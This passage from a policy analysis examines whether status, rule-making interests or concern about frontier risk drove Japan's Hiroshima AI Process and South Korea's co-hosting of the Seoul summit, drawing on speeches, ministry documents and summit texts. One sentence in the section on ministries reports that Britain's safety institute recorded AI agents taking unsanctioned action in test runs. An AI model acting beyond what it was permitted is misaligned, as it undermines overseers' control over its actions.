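| Physical systems | Tool use and control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Adds models that train other models |
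| Social harm | Bias and discrimination | Adds breaches of privacy and other laws |
| Democracy | Not in the list | Disinformation and threats to human rights |
| Chain reactions | Not in the list | An event whose effects could reach an entire city |

The Biden administration announced in the same document that it would work with allies on a strong international code of conduct. It had a text, a motive and a place in the negotiations, so American officials probably supplied the frontier clauses. Several of the other additions, such as disinformation, privacy and intellectual property, match the topics that the leaders had set in May or the council's list in Tokyo. The code therefore looks like the American list combined with the G7's earlier agenda. The texts do not show who added the items on training other models and the chain reaction, which could have come from any of the seven governments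 or the European Union.

In the code, the G7 leaders asked companies to pay attention to certain risks "as appropriate", which commits a government only to thinking the risks possible. *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, an article from the Australian computing society ACS, overstates this by describing the code as a tacit endorsement of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence as nuclear war does. The clauses are even weaker evidence of Japan's own views, because someone else most likely wrote them.

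The clauses are still some evidence of Japan's views. The G7 works by consensus, and a Japanese chair who considered self-replicating models a fantasy could have tried to keep them out of a document named after a Japanese city. In the Government of Japan's account of the process, Matsuo Yutaka, the chair of the AI Strategy Council, called the negotiators' agreement on some specifics "a great achievement". The account lists the examples of risks among the more detailed parts of the code. So the Japanese side at least did not treat the clauses as an embarrassment.

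Accepting the code's commitments required little of Japan, because the code is voluntary and Japan had no frontier developer of its own to burden. The code also closely matched existing policy in the G7 countries, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025).

On 1 December the digital ministers agreed on the complete framework. Besides the code, it contains an OECD report on generative AI, twelve principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, and a programme of joint projects. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) gives the spread of disinformation as the example of what those projects should tackle. Disinformation is also the example in the twelfth principle, the only new one, which is about digital literacy. So after adopting the frontier clauses in October, the G7 returned to its original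 concerns in what it added.

On 2 May 2024, Kishida announced the Friends Group at the OECD in Paris, with 49 countries and regions as members. Members support the spirit of the principles and the code, exchange information and attend meetings, but they have no duty to test anything. The group extended Japan's project well beyond the G7, to countries such as Kenya, Laos and Brunei, which is useful to a government that wants either recognition or widely shared rules.

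### What Japan's leaders said it was for

A fortnight after the summit, Seiji Kihara, then deputy chief cabinet secretary, explained the process to voters in *せいじ便り 94号* (2023), a newsletter from Kihara's supporters' association. Kihara wrote that AI crosses borders and therefore needs international rules, and that Japan would now lead the discussion of these rules. Kihara added that Kishida had taken the initiative among G7 leaders in meeting Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on 10 April. Kihara named crime, copyright infringement and military use as dangers, but concluded that nobody can stop technological progress and that the important thing is to put it to good use in daily life.

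Kihara drew no connection between AI and the atomic bomb, although the name Hiroshima might suggest a warning about technology and many Western commentators were comparing the two in the same months. The newsletter covers both subjects, and mentions that Kishida represents Hiroshima in parliament and has made a world without nuclear weapons his life's work.

In October 2023, Kishida told an international audience at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto that the purpose of the Hiroshima process was reliable AI (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, 2023). He named sophisticated fake images and disinformation as the risks, and suggested technology that can confirm who created a piece of information. He also promised that "we will lead the creation of international rules" from which the whole world could benefit. In the same speech he announced support for computing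 services and foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. He evidently saw no conflict between promising rules and promising subsidies.

Kishida's most widely reported remark came in Paris on the day the Friends Group launched. In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, Kishida (2024) said, "We must also confront the dark side of AI," and gave disinformation as the example. Fortune used the quotation as the headline for an Associated Press report, *'We must also confront the dark side of AI'* (2024). Without the example, the remark sounds like a warning about frontier AI. In the Japanese text, Kishida contrasted a side in the light with a side in shadow, which is a common way in Japanese to talk about advantages and drawbacks and is much less ominous than the official English.

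Disinformation is the only danger that Kishida named in that speech. He returned to it near the end, when he promised support for technology to verify the source of information. In between, he said he had launched the Hiroshima process because of the need to reduce such risks while making the most of AI. This is the closest thing to a direct statement of motive, and it concerns both disinformation and opportunity. GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the "dark side" of AI* also treated disinformation as the focus.

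Status was more prominent in Kishida's other speech that day, the keynote to the OECD's ministerial council, which Japan was chairing that year. Kishida recalled that sixty years earlier Japan had become the first Asian country to join the OECD, a step in its return to the international community. He offered Japan as a bridge to Asia, according to Jiji Press' *岸田首相、AIルールで国際枠組み OECD演説、東南アジア連携訴え* (2024). KrASIA's *Japan PM vows to lead international AI rules with new framework* presents the speech as a pledge to take the lead on global AI regulation. Much of the speech concerned membership and rank, the two forms of status, though that is to be expected in an anniversary speech to a membership organization.

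Nineteen days later Kishida sent a video message to the Seoul summit and again gave disinformation as his example of AI's risks. This was the occasion on which a speaker looking for approval would have been most likely to mention weapons or loss of control, since ministers at the summit were about to sign a statement on both. He called the summit's work complementary to the Hiroshima process and said that discussing safety would help get companies to follow the Hiroshima code.

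This consistency is evidence against Kishida personally being convinced of frontier risks. It also counts slightly against a pure status motive, because a leader who only wanted applause would have adapted the list to the audience. The simplest explanation is that Kishida did worry about AI, specifically about disinformation. He also suggested practical measures against it. But voters already recognised disinformation as a danger, so the speeches do not rule out a wish for good publicity at home.

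Japanese politicians' statements at home and abroad were broadly similar. Takaichi in 2017, Kihara in June 2023 and Kishida in Kyoto and Paris all spoke of leading. If anything, Japanese voters heard a longer list of dangers. No one told them that reducing these dangers would require sacrifices, and Kihara came closer to saying the opposite, that the world was racing to develop and use AI and Japan had to respond quickly.

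### Rotation, persistence and common rules

Japan held the G7 chair by rotation, and after ChatGPT's release any country in the chair would have had to address AI. A paragraph in the communiqué would have been enough, so holding the chair does not explain why the prime minister proposed a standing process and was proud of it.

The name is weaker evidence of ambition than it seems, because attaching the host city's name was routine. The leaders at the same summit also produced a Hiroshima vision on nuclear disarmament, another on access to medicines and a Hiroshima statement on food security, all of which Kihara's newsletter mentions. But this name lasted unusually long. The G7 kept using it when the chair passed to Italy in 2024, and Japan's communications ministry was still promoting it with a logo in 2025.

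Japan kept working on the process after its G7 presidency ended in December 2023, which suggests that it wanted more than a good summit. Iida went on to chair the Friends Group, which met in person for the first time in Tokyo in February 2025. Its membership grew from 49 to 56 countries and regions by that May and to 58 by October, and the OECD opened a framework for companies to report on how they follow the code. The Japanese government also paid for the CSIS event in April 2024 where Iida discussed the code's next steps with a Washington audience.

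The persistence of the process suggests that Japan wanted more than brief publicity, but niche diplomacy could explain it as well as real concern could. How the process has grown is more useful evidence. It has mostly added members, partners and meetings, with the reporting framework as the main exception, and none of this growth required Japan to take a burdensome precaution. Teramura and Iida list among the results of the Tokyo meeting that participants expressed strong support for Japan's "contributions and leadership". Officials who cared only about testing models might have left that line out, though diplomats include such lines in almost everything.

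Takemi offers a more generous interpretation in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue*. In 2023, some governments were legislating on AI while others relied on voluntary promises, which threatened to leave the world with a patchwork of rules. Takemi presents the process as Japanese science diplomacy in response to that problem, on the view that summit declarations alone rarely lead to lasting cooperation. This would explain the Friends Group and the long series of meetings rather well.

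It would also have served Japanese business. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that compatible rules across the G7 spare companies the cost of complying several times over. A voluntary international code also suited Japan because its officials had been arguing against regulation since 2017. When the code appeared, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post contrasted the lighter approach of Japan and the United States with that of the European Union, which was preparing binding regulation. Japan Up Close's *What Potential New Regulations Mean for Japan's AI Strategy* (2024) quotes a 2023 white paper in which Japan's governing party worried that a wide gap between Japanese policy and international discussions could isolate Japan's AI market. Japan could close such a gap by changing domestic policy or by helping to write the international rules.

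This interest in making rules is a serious alternative to status as an explanation for Japan's actions. It explains the choice of subjects in May 2023, the preference for voluntary measures, the link to data flows and officials' patience in pursuing the work through the OECD. Status explains the talk of leadership and the attention to who was first. An interest in rules alone would not give an official reason to tell constituents which G7 leader had met Sam Altman first.

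Helping the United States was a lesser reason for Japan. Washington wanted an international code and got one containing its own clauses while Japan chaired the G7. But the G7 had agreed to start the process in May, two months before the White House published the companies' commitments. American wishes may explain much of the code but not why Japan wanted a process.

Japan got both a light code of conduct and the credit for it, so it never had to choose between status and favourable rules. Premise 1 is right that Japan wanted to lead and did not need to fear frontier AI to want this. It is much less certain that status was the main reason, because Japan would have had good commercial grounds for nearly everything it did even if it had not cared about prestige.

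## Korea's reasons for co-hosting the Seoul summit

Korean officials were more open than Japanese ones about what they hoped to gain from AI diplomacy. The day before the Seoul summit, President Yoon's aides told reporters that it would increase Korea's influence and help make the country one of the top three in AI. But the summit also produced unusually specific language on frontier risk, including a promise from sixteen companies to give up any model whose dangers they could not control. This counts against the sceptical view that Korea was seeking status rather than acting on conviction, but only if Korea wanted that language and did not merely co-chair the meeting where Britain secured it.

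### A practised host

Seoul hosted the G20 leaders in 2010, and over the next three years Korea held a forum on foreign aid in Busan, the Nuclear Security Summit and a conference on cyberspace. Kim Sung-han, then vice foreign minister and later Yoon's first national security adviser, wrote in *Global Governance and Middle Powers* that such work showed leadership that "befits its middle-power status". The pace picked up in 2024, when Korea hosted the third Summit for Democracy in March, the AI summit in May and the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in September. At REAIM, 61 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", according to Ramage's *Timeline of the South Korean Government's AI Efforts*.

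Most of these meetings belonged to series that other governments had started. President Obama held the first Nuclear Security Summit, President Biden the first Summit for Democracy, the Netherlands the first meeting on military AI, and Britain the first on AI safety. Hosting a later meeting gives a country visibility without the risk that a new event will attract nobody, and it pleases the government that started the series. Pacheco Pardo (2024), a Korea specialist writing for a Brussels university, argued that Yoon's government hoped to show the value of the American alliance beyond defence by taking over Biden's Summit for Democracy, and that an earlier Korean government had hosted the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit to support Obama. Korea may have wanted to please Britain in the same way, though it depends on Britain far less than on the United States.

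Pacheco Pardo thought Korea also hosted the democracy summit to raise its standing among fellow democracies and to give Yoon photo opportunities three weeks before a parliamentary election. Electoral publicity is a poor explanation for the AI summit, which took place six weeks after that election on a timetable Britain had announced the previous November.

A desire for standing fits the AI summit better. Yoon's government was pressing for the G7 to expand, formally or informally, to include Korea and Australia, and Pacheco Pardo thought that hosting democracies would help its case. The leaders' session, a video call that Yoon co-chaired on the evening of 21 May, brought together the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, Singapore and Korea, almost exactly the expanded G7 he wanted to join. A presidential official said the organisers had mainly considered those who attended Bletchley,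 according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, so Seoul did not draw up the list to resemble an expanded G7. But Yoon's office valued the attendance, saying afterwards that hosting leaders including those of the G7 reflected Korea's determination "to secure global leadership", as The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* reported.

The Nuclear Security Summit also brought Korea prestige, but its purpose was to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and a country that borders North Korea has good reason to worry about nuclear weapons. The record makes it likely that Korea wanted status in 2024, but it contains almost nothing about whether Korean officials also feared frontier AI.

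A host's spending after a summit is more informative. Korea promoted green growth, meaning economic growth that spares the environment, both at home and through the G20. Kim reports that Korea gave $200 million to help developing countries in East Asia cope with climate change and $10 million to the Global Green Growth Institute for projects in Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia. In 2013, three years after the Seoul G20, it joined newer donors such as Norway and Qatar in committing a further $50 million for projects in eighteen countries. Kim does not connect any of this money with hosting the G20, and Korea also expected green growth to strengthen its own economy. The case therefore shows that Korea will pay for a cause it has adopted, but not that hosting a summit leads it to adopt one.

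### How Korea became co-host

Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, named Korea as the next host in her opening remarks at Bletchley on 1 November 2023, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). London and Seoul must have agreed on this before the summit began, so nothing Korean ministers heard there can have persuaded them to co-host. It is unclear who first suggested it. Three weeks later the two governments signed a science agreement that included cooperation on safe AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed UK-South Korea science and technology agreement* (2023). Co-hosting was thus part of a wider effort to bring the two countries closer.

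Korea had its own reasons to agree to co-host. As in Japan, the ambition to lead came before the alarm about frontier models. In September 2022, Yoon called for voluntary norms on digital technology in a speech in New York. A week later, two months before ChatGPT appeared, the science ministry published a digital strategy in which it foresaw Korea "playing a central role in shaping international AI norms from 2023". In Paris in June 2023, Yoon proposed an international body to write rules on digital ethics.

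*MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), the South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT's account of the Bletchley trip, shows what officials valued in co-hosting. Beneath the title, they called Korea a "powerhouse" in AI and said it was becoming a global leader in discussions of norms. As co-host of the next meeting, Korea had given opening and closing statements at the ministers' session, and the ministry counted this among the trip's three main achievements. Many countries then asked the Korean delegation for meetings. The delegation used its meetings to explain that Korea favoured minimal regulation, so as not to hold back its industry, and to seek support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo, which Busan lost to Riyadh three weeks later.

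In the same release, the ministry mentioned risks to humanity only when explaining the origins of the Bletchley summit. But Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, did promise to look carefully at a framework for testing AI and at founding a safety institute, six months before Yoon announced one.

### The briefing of 20 May 2024

Two of Yoon's aides briefed reporters on the eve of the summit. Park Sang-wook, the senior secretary for science and technology, expected that leadership on AI norms gained through the summit would increase Korea's influence and "lay the foundation for leapfrogging into an AI G3 country", meaning one of the world's top three. Wang Yun-jong, the third deputy national security adviser, said Korea's hosting showed that Yoon's digital initiatives and the strength of Korean companies had been "recognized globally". Both remarks appear in *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI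 safety summit this week*, a Korea JoongAng Daily article carried on the Korean news portal Daum.

Wang was talking about status in the strict sense of recognition by other states. Park's remark is harder to classify because he did not explain how leading on norms would help a country build better AI. The benefit might come from prestige, which attracts partners and investors, or from rules that suit Korean firms. Two days later, the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, gave some support to the second possibility. In *Opening Remarks* at the AI Global Forum, Cho (2024) complained that a patchwork of regulations makes compliance harder for industry. He added that Korea, as a leading producer of AI software and hardware, could "help shape the rules of the road".

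This briefing is the best single piece of evidence for premise 2, since officials volunteered these motives to their own public. But it is limited evidence, because any press team seeking newspaper coverage of a ninety-minute video call would talk about national advancement, whether or not that was a motive for hosting.

The aides also talked about safety. Park said Korea would urge companies to join in safety efforts. Nam (2024) reported in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that a senior presidential official expected "noticeable progress" beyond Bletchley in defining the risks and working out how to assess them. The official evidently thought Korean readers should regard this as a success. On the same day, Yoon and Sunak published a joint article in a Korean and a British newspaper, promising to press companies to evaluate and respond to risks. They also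 advised governments against regulating start-ups too heavily, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*.

### Yoon's opening speech

When he opened the leaders' session, Yoon spoke about the digital divide and deepfake-driven fake news rather than frontier risk, although the capabilities of the most advanced models were on the programme. He had already warned at Bletchley that the digital divide worsens economic inequality and that fake news threatens elections, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Presents AI and Digital Directions to World Leaders*. He had returned to AI-made disinformation at the Summit for Democracy in March. Like Kishida, Yoon raised the same worries wherever he spoke. These worries, though not about frontier AI, may well have been sincere, since a president who was feigning concern to please the British would probably have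 borrowed Sunak's examples.

Yoon then recalled calling for new digital norms at the UN General Assembly, New York University and the Sorbonne, and listed the five principles of the Digital Bill of Rights that his government had announced in September 2023: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. He described the UN's first resolution on AI and the Hiroshima AI Process as part of the same effort to set norms. In his account, Korea had been working on the problem for some time, and the summit brought everyone's efforts together. He devoted one sentence to Bletchley, although he later welcomed the "leading role" of Britain and the United States in founding safety institutes.

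Yoon's promise of a Korean institute, which he said would be a node in a global network, is the part of the speech that points most clearly towards safety. He had not announced the plan publicly before, and that day his officials were still discussing where to put the institute and how to pay for it. One official traced it to a plan from the previous month to make Korea one of the top three countries in AI, which listed safety among nine technological tasks. Lee had already raised the idea in November, so the summit more likely determined when Yoon announced the institute than whether Korea would create one. The leaders were about to endorse a network of such institutes, so a co-host without one would have looked odd.

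### The new name and the wider agenda

In its chair's statement after Bletchley, the UK government (2023) looked forward to "AI Safety Summits by the Republic of Korea and France", where participants would return to more ambitious safety policies. For a time, Korea's science ministry also called the event a meeting on AI safety. By April 2024 the two hosts had settled on "AI Seoul Summit", according to The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Seoul Summit' to be Held*. Neither government seems to have explained the change. The trade publication TechInformed guessed either that the name clashed with an existing "AI Summit" at London Tech Week or that the organisers wanted to move the focus away from safety. The first guess is weak, because Britain had used "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley without trouble. A simpler possibility is that hosts like having their city in the title, as Japan had with Hiroshima.

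Korea appears to have brought the principles of its Digital Bill of Rights to the summit and persuaded the others to adopt a shorter list as the wider agenda. In the UK government's April announcement, the British put the capabilities of frontier models first and mentioned innovation and equal access as further topics, while Lee hoped for cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion". On the eve of the summit, Song Sang-hoon, an official in Lee's ministry, spoke of "expanding beyond AI safety alone", as The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'* reported. Wang and Yoon said the same. Safety and innovation are two of the five principles in the Digital Bill of Rights, and inclusivity is close to two others, fairness and solidarity.

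Yoon's office argued that the wider agenda had made the summit series the only platform where leaders could discuss AI governance as a whole, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. Yoon stressed that leaders had agreed the Seoul Declaration, whereas Bletchley had produced only an agreement among ministers. Both claims are about the event's rank, which matters more to a host seeking status than to one trying to prevent a biological attack.

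Other governments also wanted a broader agenda. The Korean science ministry reported that countries it met at Bletchley were looking to Korea for additional topics. Sunak signed an article that listed innovation ahead of safety. France, the next host, broadened the agenda further than Korea had. It called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and French officials told CSIS that safety would be one of five subjects. So Korea's wider agenda does not show that its government cared unusually little about safety.

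The change did affect what the leaders agreed. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) has nine paragraphs. One sentence is about frontier AI, and there the leaders took note of the companies' promises. They did not mention weapons or loss of control.

### What the summit agreed on severe risks

Three other documents from the summit are much stronger. Sixteen companies signed the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Samsung and Naver from Korea. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promises to assess the dangers of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also promises to set thresholds in advance at which a severe risk would be "intolerable"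 unless reduced, and to explain how it will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

A company might decide, for example, that a model crosses a threshold if it gives an amateur substantial help in making a dangerous virus. If testing showed that a new model could do this and no safeguard reliably stopped it, the company would be committed to abandoning the model. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate. But the companies agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the French summit, so outsiders could at least see which ones had.

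On 22 May, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the European Union extended the idea of thresholds to governments. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) sets out their plan to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which a frontier model's risk becomes severe, and to define the capabilities that could cause it. They hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity, so the new topics had not displaced safety at the ministerial level. China attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

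The leaders of ten countries and the European Union approved the third document, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They expressed a "shared ambition" to build a network of safety institutes and similar bodies. They cautiously listed sharing information about models, monitoring harmful incidents and developing tests together as steps they "may" take, but building the network, unlike issuing a declaration, would require money and skilled staff.

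### Which host wanted what

The two governments announced the company commitments together and both claimed credit. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, praised the leadership of both in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. No public record of the drafting seems to exist, and most of the official documents in English come from the UK government, which had an incentive to emphasise its own part. The evidence of what each government contributed is therefore indirect, such as which of them had raised a subject earlier and which emphasised it afterwards.

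| Outcome | More likely driver | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | Britain | They continued its Bletchley agenda |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Britain | Donelan made them her main result |
| Network of institutes | Britain | The idea dates from Bletchley, and Korea had no institute |
| Innovation and inclusivity | Korea | Korean officials promoted both, and both resemble its Digital Bill of Rights |
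| Low-power AI chips | Korea | Lee had raised them at Bletchley |
| AI Global Forum and its business pledge | Korea | Yoon proposed the forum, and Korea ran it alone |

The ministers' closing remarks show the difference. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan spoke about the thresholds and added that Britain would "continue to play the leading role". Lee named safety, innovation and inclusion as the three goals of AI governance, and spoke about cooperation among safety institutes and sharing Korea's successes with low-power AI chips. He did not mention thresholds, but in the British release the day before he had warmly welcomed the company commitments and said he expected companies to take effective safety measures throughout the life of an AI system.

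Low-power chips are the clearest case of Korean influence. Lee told ministers at Bletchley that AI needed chips that use less power. Six months later, ministers in Seoul issued a statement encouraging companies to use "low-power AI chips". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* also attributes this part of the statement to Korea. Data centres do use a great deal of electricity, so the concern is reasonable, but Korea is also a major producer of semiconductors and was looking after that industry.

 

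At the AI Global Forum on 22 May, fourteen companies signed a separate text, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). The signatories promise to manage risks, cooperate with safety institutes and label AI-made content. They also promise to keep investing in state-of-the-art AI, help start-ups, train specialists and develop services for vulnerable people. They set no thresholds and do not promise to stop work on a dangerous model. Six of the fourteen were Korean. Samsung and Naver had also signed the stricter commitments the day before, but LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao signed only the softer text.

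An innocent explanation for this is that the stricter commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and no Korean company had such a model. But Samsung and Naver didn't have one either, so signing required little of them at the time. The forum's programme was also a Korean choice. Its keynote speakers included Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, who argued that governments should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. Thresholds for frontier models are based on the opposite idea, that a model can be too dangerous regardless of its intended use.

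### Whether a weaker text would have served Korea as well

Someone who believes Korea was sincere can object that it did not need any of the strong language to gain prestige. A few paragraphs on responsible AI would have been enough for that, but Korea also endorsed passages on chemical weapons and self-copying models, brought two of its largest technology companies into the commitments, and promised an institute.

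The objection has some force, but it assumes that a weak text would have brought as much prestige, which it probably would not have. Allen and Adamson of CSIS recalled that, as late as April, sceptics were suggesting Seoul would be a diminished and largely irrelevant successor to Bletchley. Several leading figures from the first summit were not coming. Korea needed results that the foreign press would take seriously, and Britain was offering some. To get a weaker text, Korea would have had to resist its own co-host, losing goodwill with nothing obvious to gain. The strong language required almost nothing of Korean companies in 2024, so even a government that cared only for status would have had good reason to accept it.

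The military AI summit that September, where Korea was the principal host, offers better evidence of sincerity. According to Ramage, the countries that endorsed the summit's blueprint called for preventing non-state actors from using AI to proliferate weapons of mass destruction. This is close to the danger that ministers had described in Seoul in May. It suggests that Korean diplomats, with North Korea's arsenals next door, took at least the weapons risks of frontier AI seriously. There is no comparable sign of Korean initiative on models that escape human control.

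Premise 2 has better support than the corresponding claim about Japan. Korea chose its role, had wanted to lead on AI norms since before ChatGPT, and told its public that the summit would raise its rank. It would almost certainly have co-hosted even if it had no fear of frontier AI. It is less certain that Korea would have declined without the prestige, because the summit also gave it a say in rules that would affect its companies, a chance to showcase its chips, and a way to do Britain a favour.

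## Which ministries were in charge and what they put first

Summit speeches are partly meant for foreign listeners, but the choice of a ministry to handle AI affects domestic policy for years, because officials tend to treat a new subject as an extension of their existing work. Industry ministry officials spend most of their time helping companies grow, so when they draft a rule on AI, they are likely to ask first what it would cost those companies. Defence or intelligence officials are more likely to ask who could use the technology to attack the country. Giving AI to an industry or science ministry is therefore some evidence that a government sees it mainly as a source of growth.

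The choice of a technology ministry is weak evidence about a government's conviction, though. Britain put its safety institute in its technology department, and the United States put its own in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Yet these two governments did more than any others to bring frontier risk into diplomacy. Britain's institute has also done serious work within that department. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A government with strong conviction about frontier risk is therefore about as likely as any other to choose a technology ministry. How the officials in charge then handled the subject is better evidence.

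### Japan's two ministries with AI expertise

Japan had little choice about which ministries would handle AI. According to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, only the communications ministry and the economy ministry (METI) have expertise in the technology, and even theirs is limited. The Cabinet Office coordinates government-wide strategy but relies on short-term transfers of staff, mostly from those two ministries. Japan also employs its civil servants for life in principle, which makes it hard to bring in specialists quickly. Kishida therefore had few other places to put the safety institute he wanted within months.

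Yoshinaga describes the communications ministry as responsible for principles and public trust, and METI for promoting industrial innovation and making the principles usable for companies. METI took the lead on domestic AI governance after 2019, when international discussion moved from writing principles to applying them. By 2023, the communications ministry was running the diplomacy through Iida, while METI oversaw the agency that would house the safety institute. The officials who negotiated the Hiroshima code and those who set up the institute worked for different ministers, so they may have had different motives.

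The foreign ministry prepares G7 leaders' summits and joins METI in regular economic talks with the United States. In a joint statement from those talks in November 2023, the two governments encouraged cooperation between NIST and Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to CSIS. A month later, Kishida announced Japan's AI safety institute and put it in that agency. His choice of agency could reflect a wish to give the Americans a convenient partner, or a wish to join the leading group by copying the American arrangement.

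### Korea's telecoms regulator and presidential council

Korea's science ministry was formed by merging a science-policy ministry with a telecommunications ministry, and the telecommunications side was given responsibility for AI (Park 2026, *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*). That side was first responsible for the post, then extended its authority to telephone carriers, internet providers and digital platforms. Park thinks the ministry wanted a single broad AI law partly because the law would take authority away from rival ministries and give it to the science ministry.

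Park, a law professor, advised the ministry against this approach in 2021 and later worked on AI policy for the presidential council, so this account comes from a participant in the dispute. If it is right, officials may want safety duties on companies because the officials would enforce them, a motive that the contrast between growth and safety leaves out.

The foreign ministry ran the AI Global Forum and presented Korean policy to other governments. The presidential office set the national goal of a place in the top three. Yoon also created a National AI Committee in 2024, which Lee has since replaced with the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, came to government from the internet company Naver. Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that Ha, on taking up the post in August 2026, said Korea must keep building its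 own AI and warned that American export controls on the best models could return at any time. That warning was about losing access to frontier AI rather than about the risks of the technology itself.

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) houses the safety institute. This suits the institute's research, but it puts safety staff inside an organisation that mostly works on making technology more capable. The staff have still had some say in regulation. In January 2025 the science ministry assigned the institute to draft the guideline on safety duties for the largest models, and the ministry published it with ETRI a year later, according to Park.

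Korea's AI law does not cover defence or national security. In November 2026 the presidential council decided to seek separate legislation for them, according to 김's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026).

### Ministers' plans and speeches

CSIS found that Japan's AI strategy of April 2022 referred to governance far less often than other countries' strategies of the period. The AI Strategy Council's summary of May 2023 was a real change because it dealt mainly with the risks of generative AI, though it barely touched on frontier risk. The council wanted companies to act voluntarily for the time being, and in June it told the two ministries to merge their existing guidelines for business. The preface to the merged version, published in April 2024, gives three reasons for avoiding detailed rules: Japan needs AI because its workforce is shrinking, law changes more slowly than technology, and regulation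 could stifle innovation.

In various Japanese strategy documents, the chapter on AI risk begins with Japan's "international contribution". Few foreigners would notice this order, so officials probably did not choose it to impress them. It fits an interest in both status and rule-making, and is hard to reconcile with a government whose first concern was the danger of AI. CSIS concludes that Japanese policy is more concerned with making countries' rules compatible than with reducing risks at home.

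Kishida's successors used similar language. In December 2024 Ishiba promised a legal system for AI that would be "a model for the world". When the law passed, he said it both promoted innovation and addressed risks, and aimed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Takaichi's November 2026 warning about loss of control was much more specific about frontier risk than either statement.

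On 8 May 2024, two weeks before the Seoul summit, Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, pressed parliament to pass the AI law that month, warning that the opportunity would otherwise be lost. In December his successor, Yoo Sang-im, urged parliament to pass it quickly for the good of the country. When the law took effect in January 2026, the science ministry called it the foundation for becoming a top-three power and said it focused on promoting industry.

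Korean ministries also report on their work to the president, and the science ministry's session in July 2026 dealt mainly with Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software weaknesses as well as an expert can. The United States had restricted its export and then partly lifted the restriction. President Lee compared relying on Mythos to letting someone else guard one's front door, according to 서 (2026), in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"*. The ministry promised a Korean model specialised in security by the end of the year and, in the longer run, a general model to match Mythos.

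The ministry thus took one frontier risk, AI-assisted hacking, quite seriously, and its response was to build more powerful Korean AI. Korean policy in 2026 is therefore difficult to sort into promotion and safety. In October the ministry raised the target of its national model project to one of the world's best models, which would beat the open models of Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, according to the Electronic Times's *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편* (2026).

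The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave the clearest statement of priorities in September. He wanted Korea to push ahead boldly with AI research and industrial use while keeping effective safeguards. He rejected slowing down, because a leading country that adjusts its speed is in a quite different position from one still catching up (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'”*). On this view, Korea should manage the dangers of AI, but only with measures that do not delay it. This falls short of frontier-risk conviction as the thesis defines it, since delay is one of the main sacrifices that precaution can require.

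In November the presidential council approved seven task forces, each with a deadline. One is to identify ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027 to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Another is to produce a system for diagnosing AI security and at least three scenarios for data centre failures by March. The other five cover young people, international cooperation, culture, training data and an all-Korean set of chips, models and services. Two of the seven touch on frontier risk, although preparing for superintelligence could mean profiting from it as much as protecting against it. Safety was one of nine tasks in the top-three plan of April 2024, but the two shares are not comparable because those nine were research topics and these seven are joint projects of several ministries.

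### The two laws

Both countries have since passed general AI laws. These are better evidence of priorities than speeches are, because they define what ministries must do and may demand of companies.

| | Japan's AI Promotion Act | Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Purpose | To promote research, development and use of AI | To protect rights and dignity, improve life and strengthen competitiveness |
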